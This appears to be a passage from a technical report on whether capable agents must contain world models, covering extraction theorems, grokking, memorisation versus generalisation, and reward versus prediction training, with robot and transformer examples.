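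1. The examiner offers the robot a goal with two alternatives. In one, the robot moves east at once and then makes 20 attempts to get from cell 37 to cell 38, of which at most k succeed. In the other, it moves north at once and then makes 20 such attempts, of which more than k succeed.
2. The examiner records only the robot's first move, which shows which alternative it has chosen.
3. The examiner repeats this with different values of k and finds the smallest k for which the robot chooses "at most k".

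The robot can always get back to cell 37 for another attempt, and it has no control over whether its wheels slip. The goal is therefore a bet on the number of successes. Near the middle of the range, the best possible chances are:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.77 | More than k |
| 13 | 0.39 | 0.61 | More than k |
| 14 | 0.58 | 0.42 | At most k |
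| 15 | 0.76 | 0.24 | At most k |

An optimal robot switches at k = 14, the median number of successes. The published algorithm estimates P as (14 − ½) / 20 = 0.675. The proof of the general bound uses 14 / 20, which happens to equal the true P here. Each attempt counts as two sub-goals, one for moving east from cell 37 and one for the result. The 20 attempts and the opening move make a depth of 41, for which the bound allows an error of 0.10. Any P between about 0.67 and 0.72 would lead to the same switching point, so a finer estimate requires more attempts.

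A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place, but δ limits how far off it can be. Choosing "at most 13" would give it a 39% chance instead of 61%, a relative shortfall of about 36%. If δ is 0.2, the robot cannot make that mistake and must switch at exactly 14. If δ is 0.5, it can switch at 13, 14 or 15, so the estimate is between 0.625 and 0.725.

The examiner never looks inside the robot and doesn't need to watch the 20 attempts. By repeating the questions for all 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of cell, move and next cell, the examiner would reconstruct the whole list of transition probabilities.

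### Immediate goals and single goals

The theorem depends on both long horizons and varied goals, and further results show what happens when either is missing.

Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues drops the long horizon and considers an agent that is optimal for every goal it must achieve at the very next step, such as "be in cell 38 next". The agent only needs to know which move is most likely to get it there. If that move is east, the agent chooses it whether it works 70% or 90% of the time. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so any action is optimal whatever the probabilities are. The agent's policy therefore puts no limit on any individual transition probability, though its choices can still reveal that one move is at least as good as another.

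Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, keep the long horizon but consider only one goal. They calculate how much someone who initially considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely would learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. The answer is exactly N log₂ M bits for N states and M actions, which is 200 bits for 100 cells and four moves.

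The robot's 100 stored moves can hold no more information than this, compared with 2,800 bits for the transition table. A robot with one permanent destination can therefore act perfectly without storing most of the information that a map contains. Herbert, Brooks's can-collecting robot, also had only one errand, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average error fell with more experience and with deeper goals:

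| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals made little difference for agents with only 500 steps of experience, presumably because these agents had not learned the probabilities. With 10,000 steps, an agent would have tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, so the extraction seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

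Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's premise for any δ below 1. The extraction worked anyway, and the average error fell with depth at about the rate in the theorem. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the extraction to work.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about how agents come to have models, because its agents were model-based by design. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The extraction algorithm had no access to those estimates, so recovering them was a fair test of the algorithm. But the experiment does not show that a model-free learner would acquire a model.

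### Randomised agents and fewer goals

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random. An agent that flips a coin for every bet gets at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices carry no information about the environment. The extended theorem therefore requires δ to be below ½. Its error bound is also looser. For an optimal agent, 20 attempts and a P of 0.7, the bound is 0.19, compared with 0.10 in the original theorem.

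Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. A bet such as "at most 14 successes out of 20" combines a huge number of sequences, one for every possible order of successes and failures. The simpler goals have only two alternatives, such as 33 successes in a row or ten failures in a row. If P is 0.7, an optimal robot chooses 33 successes over ten failures, but ten failures over 34 successes. These two choices place P between 0.697 and 0.701. The error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than 1/√n. The algorithm in the 20-state experiment also used bets of this kind.

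However, this precision relies on very unlikely outcomes. The chance of 33 successes in a row is about eight in a million, and that of ten failures in a row is about six in a million. An examiner could not confirm that the robot was good at such goals by watching it succeed, so the premise of competence would be very hard to check by observation.

### Agents that cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it cannot observe the state directly. Cifuentes proved that the theorem still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals only require the agent to place the right bet at the start. It doesn't need to know where it is, because it will eventually make all 20 attempts by wandering at random.

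Cifuentes points out that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, because wandering would no longer be the best strategy. The extension therefore has little bearing on the camera robot, whose goals would normally refer to its observations and have time limits.

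Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes an approach better suited to that robot. Its goals are bets on future observations, like the tests in a predictive state representation, and it assumes only that the agent does well on average. If one side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, an agent that chooses the wrong side with probability w falls short of the best possible success rate by:

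δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

For a 70–30 bet, m is 0.2 and δ is 0.57w. An agent that falls short by 5% on such bets therefore chooses the wrong side less than 9% of the time.

This gives a reason to have memory. Suppose the robot must bet on which side it will see the charger in the two identical-looking corridors. If it visits both equally often and its internal state is the same in each, it will lose half its bets on average. A robot that does much better must therefore remember something about how it got there. Nayebi proves general results of this kind, but adds that they cannot show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

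This version is closer to this report's definition of a world model, because it concerns what a latent state must preserve from the history. It still sets only a minimum, since a robot that remembered every image it had received would also meet it.

### Changes in the environment

All the results so far keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) kept the goal fixed and varied the environment. They proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

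The camera robot might have to guess whether someone is in the kitchen from whether the kitchen light is on. Suppose the light is on exactly when someone is there, which is 30% of the time. Then someone jams the switch so that the light stays on. If people had been turning on the light when they arrived, the kitchen is still occupied only 30% of the time, and the robot should guess that it is empty. If people had been coming in because they saw the light, the kitchen is now always occupied. The robot's earlier observations are the same in both cases, so it also needs to know what causes what to choose the right guess.

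Richens and Everitt represent such knowledge as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. They consider changes that alter one variable regardless of the values of the others, and random mixtures of such changes. Their algorithm varies the proportions in the mixture to find the point at which the agent's best decision switches, much as the later theorem varies k. For almost all decision tasks of the type they study, an optimal agent's decisions determine the whole network of variables that affect its success. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered network grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

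The theorem requires a separate policy for each change, so the agent in effect knows what has changed. It also covers only decisions that do not influence the environment, such as guessing or classifying. It therefore applies to the robot's guess about the kitchen but not to its movements.

Richens and colleagues later concluded that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. In their setting, a list of transition probabilities is enough to plan for any goal. An agent can use the list to predict that the light and the people will appear together at the next step, but it generally cannot tell from the list which causes the other.

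### The good regulator theorem

The claim that good control requires a model is much older. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's theorem proves something much weaker than its title. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the system's behaviour as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model in which the actions stand for the states, but the policy may assign the same action to every state. A robot that keeps a door shut by always pushing on it would count as a model of the door, although nobody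 could work out from its behaviour what would happen if it pulled.

The newer theorem avoids this problem by requiring success at many goals. If the actual number of successes is usually about 14, one constant action cannot win both the bet on "at most 5 successes" and the bet on "at most 18 successes". Nayebi also attributes the weakness of the 1970 theorem to its lack of long horizons, since a trivial policy can be enough for immediate control but fails when a goal takes several coordinated steps.

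Richens and colleagues likewise distinguish their result from the theorems of decision theory that assign beliefs to any agent whose choices are consistent. Those theorems describe the beliefs an agent acts as if it had, and those beliefs may be false. One could even assign beliefs to an agent that acts completely at random. Their theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

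### Containing a model and using one

A table that listed the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem's premises as well as any planner. Like the tic-tac-toe lookup table, it would have nothing inside that resembled a model of the environment, but an examiner could still extract every transition probability from its answers. Richens and colleagues accept this, writing that the theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use", such as planning. The conference version was Richens, Everitt and Abel's *General agents need world models* (2025). The later title replaces "need" with "contain", which is closer to what they proved.

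The distinction matters when the environment changes, as with the two robots that followed the same stored moves until someone locked a door. The theorem assumes that the transition probabilities never change, so it does not cover the situation in which a usable model helps most. It applies equally to the robot that kept its transition table and the one that deleted it.

A real agent could not store a table for all goals of great depth, since Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. But this objection to the table depends on a memory limit, which the theorem does not assume. A table covering only the 20 bets for each of the 40,000 transitions would hold 800,000 opening moves, which is manageable.

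The theorem does rule out any collection of associations that carries too little information about the environment. If a robot follows the same rules whether a move works 40% or 70% of the time, it will do badly on some long goal in one of the two cases. Training that makes an agent good at all such goals must therefore give the agent this information in some form.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is correct if it means that an agent cannot become general without learning about the dynamics of its environment. The theorem does not imply that designers must build in a dynamics model or that the agent must plan. A model-free training method could still produce a general agent, whose policy would implicitly contain information about the dynamics. The theorem also does not guarantee that any training method will succeed. Richens and colleagues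 stress that general competence is at least as hard to achieve as an accurate model, so an agent may not become competent at all in an environment that is too complex to model.

The information must also be somewhere in a network's internal activity, because the network computes its policy from that activity. This is a reason to look for internal models with probes, but it does not guarantee that a simple probe will find one. Editing a network's internal state, as in the Othello experiments, can give evidence that the network uses the information, which querying a policy for its choices cannot provide.

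### Compression and rare transitions

The theorem does not cover compression, which is half of the definition of a world model used here. Its agent receives the state directly, so there are no observations to summarise. Each of the camera's images could be treated as a state, since the number of possible images is finite, but a small error for each transition would then not show that a model can predict. Sensor noise makes almost every image unique, so the probability of any particular next image would be close to zero, and a "model" that gave every image a probability of zero would have a tiny error while predicting nothing.

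The same problem affects rare events in small environments. The bound limits the absolute error, and even a small absolute error can be larger than the probability of a rare event. With n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound allows an estimate of zero for any transition with a probability below about 4%. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need not learn every rare transition. They consider this reasonable because such agents may need only a sparse model of common events.

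This is less reassuring if the rare event is a fall down the stairs. Suppose that moving east from a certain cell makes the robot fall 1% of the time, and that someone can always put it back. In the bets with 20 attempts, an optimal robot would choose "at most 0 falls" whether the chance of a fall was 1% or 3%, because in both cases no falls is more likely than at least one. With a 1% chance, at least one fall becomes more likely than none only at 69 attempts, which requires goals of depth 139.

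### How far competence can extend

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the premise that an agent is competent at all goals up to some depth. They prove that any suboptimal deterministic agent that acts only on the current state and the goal will violate this premise, for any δ below 1, once goals are deep enough. A small shortfall can grow through repetition. An agent that achieves one sub-goal at 99% of the best possible rate will achieve 200 independent repetitions of it at only 13% of the best possible rate.

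This limits the claim that goals of unlimited depth make the extracted model arbitrarily accurate. If such an agent is not optimal, we cannot hold δ fixed while increasing n forever. An imperfect agent may still satisfy the premise at a given depth, and the original bound then applies.

Lu and colleagues think that real agents know only certain transitions accurately, and they call this a world model "in pieces". An agent can succeed while being completely wrong about parts of the environment that do not matter to its tasks. They therefore test one transition at a time, with bets on whether exactly r or exactly r + 1 attempts will succeed. For transitions that pass, they prove a tighter bound on the error, which is at most 1/42 (about 0.024) with 20 attempts and an optimal agent.

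They also tested agents in a maze with 625 states. When a key and a door were at transitions that had passed the test, the agent took nearly the shortest path to both. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed, it behaved erratically and often went round in loops. But the test needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference, so it can't be used to learn about an unknown environment.

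Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can be misleading. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, someone can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that moving east from cell 37 works about half the time, and so switches its bet at k = 10. The extraction would return 0.475 instead of 0.675, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

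### Extracting models for safety checks

Richens and colleagues hope that extracting world models could make capable agents safer. Several proposals for AI safety rely on an accurate predictive model of the environment, for example to check a plan before an agent carries it out. But model-free agents may become capable in environments that people can't yet model, and a supervisor who knows less than the agent cannot easily judge its plans. According to the theorem, the agent's policy contains the missing model, which becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long goals. The supervisor could extract this model and use it to check the agent's plans.

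The hope is reasonable in principle, but the theorem does not yet provide a practical method. The algorithm estimates one transition at a time, so it can handle 20 states but not camera images. Richens and colleagues call for algorithms that scale better. The extracted model might also omit rare accidents, which matter most for a safety check.

The result of Lu and colleagues poses a more basic problem, because the extraction is reliable only if the agent is competent at the goals in question. A supervisor who didn't already understand the environment would have trouble telling whether the extracted model was accurate or reflected the agent's mistakes, while one who did could test the agent's competence but would have less need of its model.

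Richens and colleagues offer a version of the theorem that avoids this requirement. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the same questions reveal those beliefs, whether or not they are true. This could help a supervisor understand why an agent prefers a plan, even if it cannot show that the plan is safe. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it, which the original theorem was meant to establish.

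## Limited memory and varied environments as a pressure

The theorem on varied goals sets no limit on memory, so an agent could satisfy it with an enormous table of responses. Thane Ruthenis, who has written several online essays on how learning systems develop world models, starts from the fact that memory is limited. Ruthenis argues in one essay that a limited store of responses fails in a sufficiently varied environment, and in another that it fails when rewards depend on long chains of causes.

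### The coverage argument

*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* considers an agent that stores pairs of situations and good actions. An action counts as good if it leaves the agent able to obtain most of the value still available. The argument has four premises:

1. The more similar two situations are, the more likely it is that an action that works well in one also works well in the other.
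2. The agent can store only so many pairs, because memory, training time and data are limited. Ruthenis generously assumes that training spreads these pairs as widely as possible over the environment.
3. The agent can work out a response to a new situation from the actions it has stored for similar ones, and it succeeds more often the more similar they are. For any required success rate, there is therefore a distance beyond which stored pairs no longer help.
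4. In some environments, a typical situation is farther than this from every stored pair.

In such an environment, copying or blending stored actions fails too often. Ruthenis concludes that training would push the agent to infer the probable state of the environment from its observations and then compute a response to that state. An agent that keeps storing new pairs as it acts can go longer without doing this, because its next situation usually resembles its last.

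Ruthenis allows that the agent might compute its response directly, as a calculator does, rather than search for actions that lead to a goal. An agent that infers the state and then applies a fixed formula makes no predictions. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect the encoder of a world model than the dynamics model.

### Thirty doors

Suppose the robot's building has 30 doors, each independently open or closed. Even if the robot always has the same starting cell and destination, there are 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible situations. Suppose also that a response stored for one situation works in the 30 others that differ from it by one door. Each stored case then covers 31 situations, so the robot needs at least 2³⁰ / 31, or about 35 million, cases.

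If each door opens and closes independently, 30 short rules are enough to predict all the doors. One rule might be that door 12 stays closed unless the robot pushes it. The robot also needs its map of the building to plan a route.

The number of stored cases depends heavily on how far each response carries over:

| Doors by which a situation may differ from a stored case | Situations covered by each case | Minimum number of cases |
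|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.07 billion |
| 1 | 31 | 35 million |
| 2 | 466 | 2.3 million |
| 3 | 4,526 | 237,000 |
| 5 | 174,437 | 6,200 |

A large network could store even the 35 million cases. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type transformers can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If each case takes 30 bits for the doors and one bit for the choice between two routes, the table needs about 300 million weights, and the paper mentions a language model with 8 billion. But each additional door doubles the size of the table, while adding only one rule to the model of the doors. The 8 billion weights could hold the table for 34 doors but not for 35.

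This comparison relies on the doors being independent. If each door's next state depended on all 30 doors, a table of the rule for one door would need at least 1.07 billion entries, and the model could be larger than the stored responses. Limited memory therefore favours a model only if the environment has many situations but simple rules.

It also requires a task in which the system has to consider the features together. If the robot's job were to close every open door it passed, one association would be enough for any number of doors. One association isn't enough to plan a route, because whether door 12 is useful depends on which doors beyond it are open.

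### What counts as similar

Counting the doors that differ between two situations is a poor way to measure their similarity. Closing one door on the robot's route may change its best move, while closing ten doors in another wing does not. In Ruthenis's more extreme example, shuffling all the galaxies beyond the solar system would alter most of the universe but hardly any plan on Earth, whereas replacing humanity with an alien civilisation would alter very little of the universe but nearly every plan.

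Ruthenis derives a formula for determining whether an environment requires a world model, but calls its components unwieldy and is not sure which measure to use.

One could define situations as similar if they call for the same action. The first premise would then be true by definition, but the robot would have to judge similarity from its camera images. To recognise that two different images call for the same move, it has to work out which of the relevant doors are open. A network that matches situations well may therefore contain much of an encoder, and there may be no sharp distinction between interpolating and inferring the state.

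It is also unclear how far large networks can interpolate. Ruthenis suggested that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, worked roughly by blending its responses to similar prompts, but we can infer little from this about the much stronger models of 2026. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most language models train on each text only about once. If such a model has a low loss on a text before training on it, it must have interpolated or combined what it learned from other texts. However, the taxi networks' failures after detours show that interpolation can fail even on inputs close to the training data.

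Ruthenis assumes, without measuring, that real environments are varied enough. Language models, at least, do have limited memory. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes, but its training text took up around 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. The model must therefore discard or compress most of the text, though this does not show whether the compressed form is a world model.

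### Rewards at the end of a long chain of causes

In its argument from causal distance, *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes the environment as a set of variables. At each step, every variable updates based on the variables that directly influence it. The agent can set one variable and aims to give another, the reward variable, a certain value.

If the agent can set the reward variable directly, it needs no other information. If its action takes one step to reach the reward variable, the right action also depends on whatever else influences that variable. If the action takes two steps, the agent must also account for the other influences on the intermediate variable, and for everything that will change the reward variable's other influences before the action affects it. Ruthenis calls this widening set of influences a "causality cone".

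If each variable has three direct influences and none of them overlap, the reward n steps from now depends on 3ⁿ present variables, one of which is the agent's action. That leaves 2 other variables for one step, 8 for two, 26 for three and 59,048 for ten. Even 26 yes-or-no variables have about 67 million combinations, so lengthening the chain of causes can quickly produce the variety that the coverage argument depends on.

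Real influences overlap, and Ruthenis notes that some may reliably cancel out, in which case a simpler, higher-level description is enough. The argument also depends on how much the other variables change. In the corridor with a charger ten moves away, nothing else varies, so a Q-learner can store one move per cell. An agent that can observe disturbances and correct for them as it goes, as Herbert did, doesn't have to foresee them all.

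*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* considers whether an agent needs one model or several. If a system plays chess and argues with people, but the two activities never affect each other, separate models are enough. If it argues with its opponent during a match, the opponent's moves may reveal how they think, and the argument may distract them from the game. The system then benefits from combining what it knows about chess with what it knows about arguing.

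Ruthenis calls the evidence for such unified models mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower accordingly but did not mention it when the conversation was about Rome.

### Delayed generalisation in arithmetic

Researchers can test the coverage argument precisely with arithmetic, because they know how many answers a network would have to memorise and know that a short rule could replace them. In *Grokking* (2022), an early experiment of this kind, Power, Burda and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97. In this arithmetic, a / b is the number c for which b × c leaves the remainder a when divided by 97. For example, 1 / 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves the remainder 1. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol and trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations.

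The network answered the training equations almost perfectly after fewer than 1,000 steps. It took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half of the equations, which were not used in training, and improved very little on that half before step 100,000. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained the delay by the cost of each solution. Many training programs use weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights:

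L = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here θ is the list of all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A network can lower its prediction loss by giving the right answers more confidently, but this usually takes larger weights. A solution is efficient if it reaches a given confidence with small weights.

According to Varma and colleagues, the network memorises first because this is quicker to learn. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while a general rule requires weights of the same size for any number of examples. Above a critical number of examples, the rule requires smaller weights than memorising, and training gradually shifts the network towards it.

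This explanation led them to predict the reverse effect, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full set of equations for addition modulo 113 until the networks answered every one correctly. Then they continued training on a small part of the set. When this part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining equations fell almost to zero, although the rule the networks had learned still gave the right answer to every training example. As predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

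They also trained new networks on slightly more examples than their estimate of the critical number. At least six of 200 runs ended with a mixture of the two solutions, and one of these answered 83% of the unseen equations correctly.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues did not use it in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that gradient descent also favours more efficient solutions.

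Other early studies found grokking outside arithmetic and even outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok*, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in methods such as linear regression in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay in how language models learn grammar.

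A network trained on varied examples may still fail to find a rule. Power and colleagues' networks memorised the training equations for the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 but did not generalise within the allowed training time, even when they trained on 95% of the possible equations.

### Memory and speed

Networks with enough room to memorise their training data often learn a rule instead, so a lack of memory does not seem to be the only thing that makes them do this. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that smaller transformers learned modular division without any delay between fitting the training data and generalising, even when they had enough capacity to memorise every training answer. The delay appeared consistently only in larger transformers.

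Song and Ye explain this by comparing how long a network takes to learn division with how long it takes to memorise random answers that contain the same amount of information. The delay began at roughly the network size where memorising became the faster of the two. The time needed to memorise followed a simple formula:

T ≈ 12 · e^(11.1f)

T is the number of passes through the data, and f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Memorising takes about 3,100 passes if the data fill half the capacity, but only about 37 if they fill a tenth. Spare capacity therefore speeds up memorising, as well as making it possible.

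Their measurements also implied that for division modulo a prime above about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorise first. In tests with the primes 197 and 199, no network size produced a delay in all ten runs. A large enough set of cases can therefore favour a general rule even in a network that could memorise them all, so the coverage argument depends less on scarce memory than Ruthenis's version suggests.

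Severely limiting a network's memory does not ensure that it learns a general rule. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. A network with 1,460 weights solved these four problems in all 40 attempts, while networks with between 5,260 and 10.6 million weights failed every time. But when the problems included numbers from 10 to 19, the small network solved none of the additions and fewer than 5% of the subtractions. Four unseen problems are weak evidence for any general claim about network size.

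### A threshold in the number of tasks

Coverage can also concern tasks rather than single answers. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave transformers sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example had eight random numbers and a target, which was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The weights were hidden but stayed the same throughout a sequence. The transformer had to predict each target from the examples before it.

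Each list of eight coefficients was one task, and training used a fixed set of tasks with new examples every time. The transformer could succeed either by memorising the tasks and combining those that best fitted the current examples, or by estimating the coefficients from the examples with regression, which works for any task. Memorising gave the lowest possible training loss because training never used a task outside the set.

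The transformers trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they had memorised them, and did badly on new ones. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the transformers came close to the best possible regression on new tasks, although memorising would have lowered their training loss further. Training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the transformers closer to memorisation below the threshold and closer to regression above it.

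The threshold rose only moderately as the tasks became more complex, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 coefficients to about 66,000 for 32. The number of tasks a transformer would have to memorise to cover the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the transformers switched to a general method long before their training tasks covered that range. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, as expected if less memory favours the general method. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold.

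Later work has questioned whether the general method lasts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the balance between the two strategies as a trade-off between loss and complexity:

ln(P_mem / P_gen) = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − C

P_mem and P_gen are the weights the theory gives to memorising and generalising. N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising, and C is the penalty for the greater complexity of memorising. The constants γ and α, and a third constant inside C, are fitted to the behaviour of trained transformers.

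At first C dominates, so the transformer generalises. As N grows, the first term can overtake C, and the transformer starts to memorise. More tasks increase C and delay this change. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their transformers slowly moved towards memorising, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had concluded. They also found that wider networks memorised more.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, each with ten states and its own probabilities for moving between them. With fewer than about 94 processes, the transformers memorised them. With between 94 and about 7,000, they first learned a general method and later switched to memorising. Above that, they seemed to lack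 the capacity to memorise and kept the general method. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because transformers near this limit would take extremely long to switch.

They also traced how each strategy worked. The memorising transformers compressed the sequence into a short list of numbers that identified the process, and used this list and the current state to predict the next state. When the researchers replaced the list with one from another process, the transformer's predictions followed that other process. The generalising transformers predicted the next state from what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence.

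The memorising transformers are closer to a world model as defined here, because they infer a compact latent state and predict from it, although they model only the processes in their training data. The experiments therefore support the claim that variety favours general methods over stored cases, but a general method need not be a world model.

### Heuristics that form first

Even in a varied environment, an agent's early heuristics may prevent it from learning something better. *Convergence Towards World-Models* points out that an agent begins to form heuristics long before it has a complete model. Suppose the robot's charger is usually under a green lamp, and the robot has learned to drive towards green light. If this works on 95% of trips, a mechanism that locates the charger itself can help on only the other 5%. The older heuristic has also received more credit, so it usually prevails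 when the two disagree. Ruthenis expects such substitutes to be common when the reward is many causal steps away, because the agent will find good ones before it finds what the reward depends on.

Experiments by Gibson and colleagues suggest how an early lead can become permanent. When one part of a network predicts better than another early in training, it gains more influence over the output. Training then adjusts that part more and the other part less, even if the other part would eventually have predicted better. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 transformers, with different random starting weights, on 94 processes. The transformers tended to develop the general method either early or not at all within 50,000 steps.

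Slowing the learning of the general method roughly doubled the number of processes needed for the transformer to use that method instead of memorising, although the data and the architecture stayed the same. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the transformer the identity of the process, raised the number about tenfold.

Grokking shows that a network can also replace an early solution later in training. According to Varma and colleagues, after the network has fitted its training data, the penalty on large weights still favours the rule that needs smaller weights. The robot's heuristic is more likely to persist if nothing in training penalises it.

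### When the pressure fails

In the building with 30 doors, stored responses can be enough for several reasons:

- The task may be narrow. If the robot's errand depends on only two doors, there are four situations to learn, however many doors the building has.
- Memory may be ample for the number of situations. Ten doors have 1,024 combinations, which fit in a small table. A network might still find a general rule if it learns the rule faster than the table.
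- The same situations may keep coming back. If a caretaker opens and closes the doors in the same 24 patterns every day, the robot needs 24 responses. If 1,000 patterns account for 99% of its trips, a table of 1,000 responses is right at least 99% of the time.

Repetition may even undo what the robot has learned. Ungrokking suggests that a network with a general solution could lose it if it trained for long on only a few of those patterns. Recording more trips through the same patterns would not help, since Raventós and colleagues' transformers got worse at new tasks when they were trained on more data from a small set of tasks. Someone would have to open and close the doors in new combinations to make stored responses fail during training.

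## Training on reward alone and training on prediction

The robot can make the same trips through the same 30 doors and learn different things from them, depending on what the training program measures. Under a reward objective, the program measures only how much reward the robot collects. Under a prediction objective, it compares each new image with what the network predicted:

- Reward: maximise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ rₜ.
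- Prediction: minimise the expected value of −Σₜ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

A robot that runs errands may have a wall clock in its camera's view. If no errand depends on the time, knowing what the clock will show improves the robot's predictions but earns it no reward. A model that is right only about reward and value, called a value-equivalent model, can therefore be enough to earn the highest possible reward. Training on prediction favours learning anything predictable in the camera's view, whether or not it helps with the errands.

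### How much feedback each step gives

The objectives also differ in how much information they provide for training. If the robot reaches the charger on 15% of its trips, the outcome of each trip provides 0.61 bits on average. At a success rate of 1%, it provides only 0.08 bits. By contrast, a trip of 100 steps gives the network about 1.2 million pixel values to predict.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, describe the same imbalance in language-model agents that work by typing commands into a computer's terminal. With Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, often fewer than 15% of attempts solved the task. A common training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt each task several times and gives attempt i an advantage:

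Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative, so it does not distinguish the command that solved the task from the useless ones around it. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. For a task that the agent solves 1% of the time, this happens 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶).

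The terminal's replies contain far more information than the outcome. Before Qwen3-8B was trained on these replies, its prediction loss on terminal output was about 0.29 nats per token, or roughly 420 bits for 1,000 tokens. That is almost 700 times the 0.61 bits in the outcome, although some of this information concerns file names and other details that may never matter.

### Models that fill in missing observations

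Reward alone can still produce a predictive model if the agent cannot do its task without one. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) created this need by withholding some observations. At each step, the agent's policy received the real observation with probability p. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, computed from the previous observation and action. Training adjusted both networks only to increase reward, and never compared the generated observations with the real ones.

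In one task, the agent had to move a cart so that a hanging pole swung up and stayed balanced. Agents could do this when one observation in ten was real, and about half the time when one in twenty was. The researchers then trained new policies entirely on generated observations and tested them on the real task. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. This worked more often when the network generating the observations came from an agent that had received few real ones. Agents that received many real observations had little need for this network, and it did not learn the dynamics.

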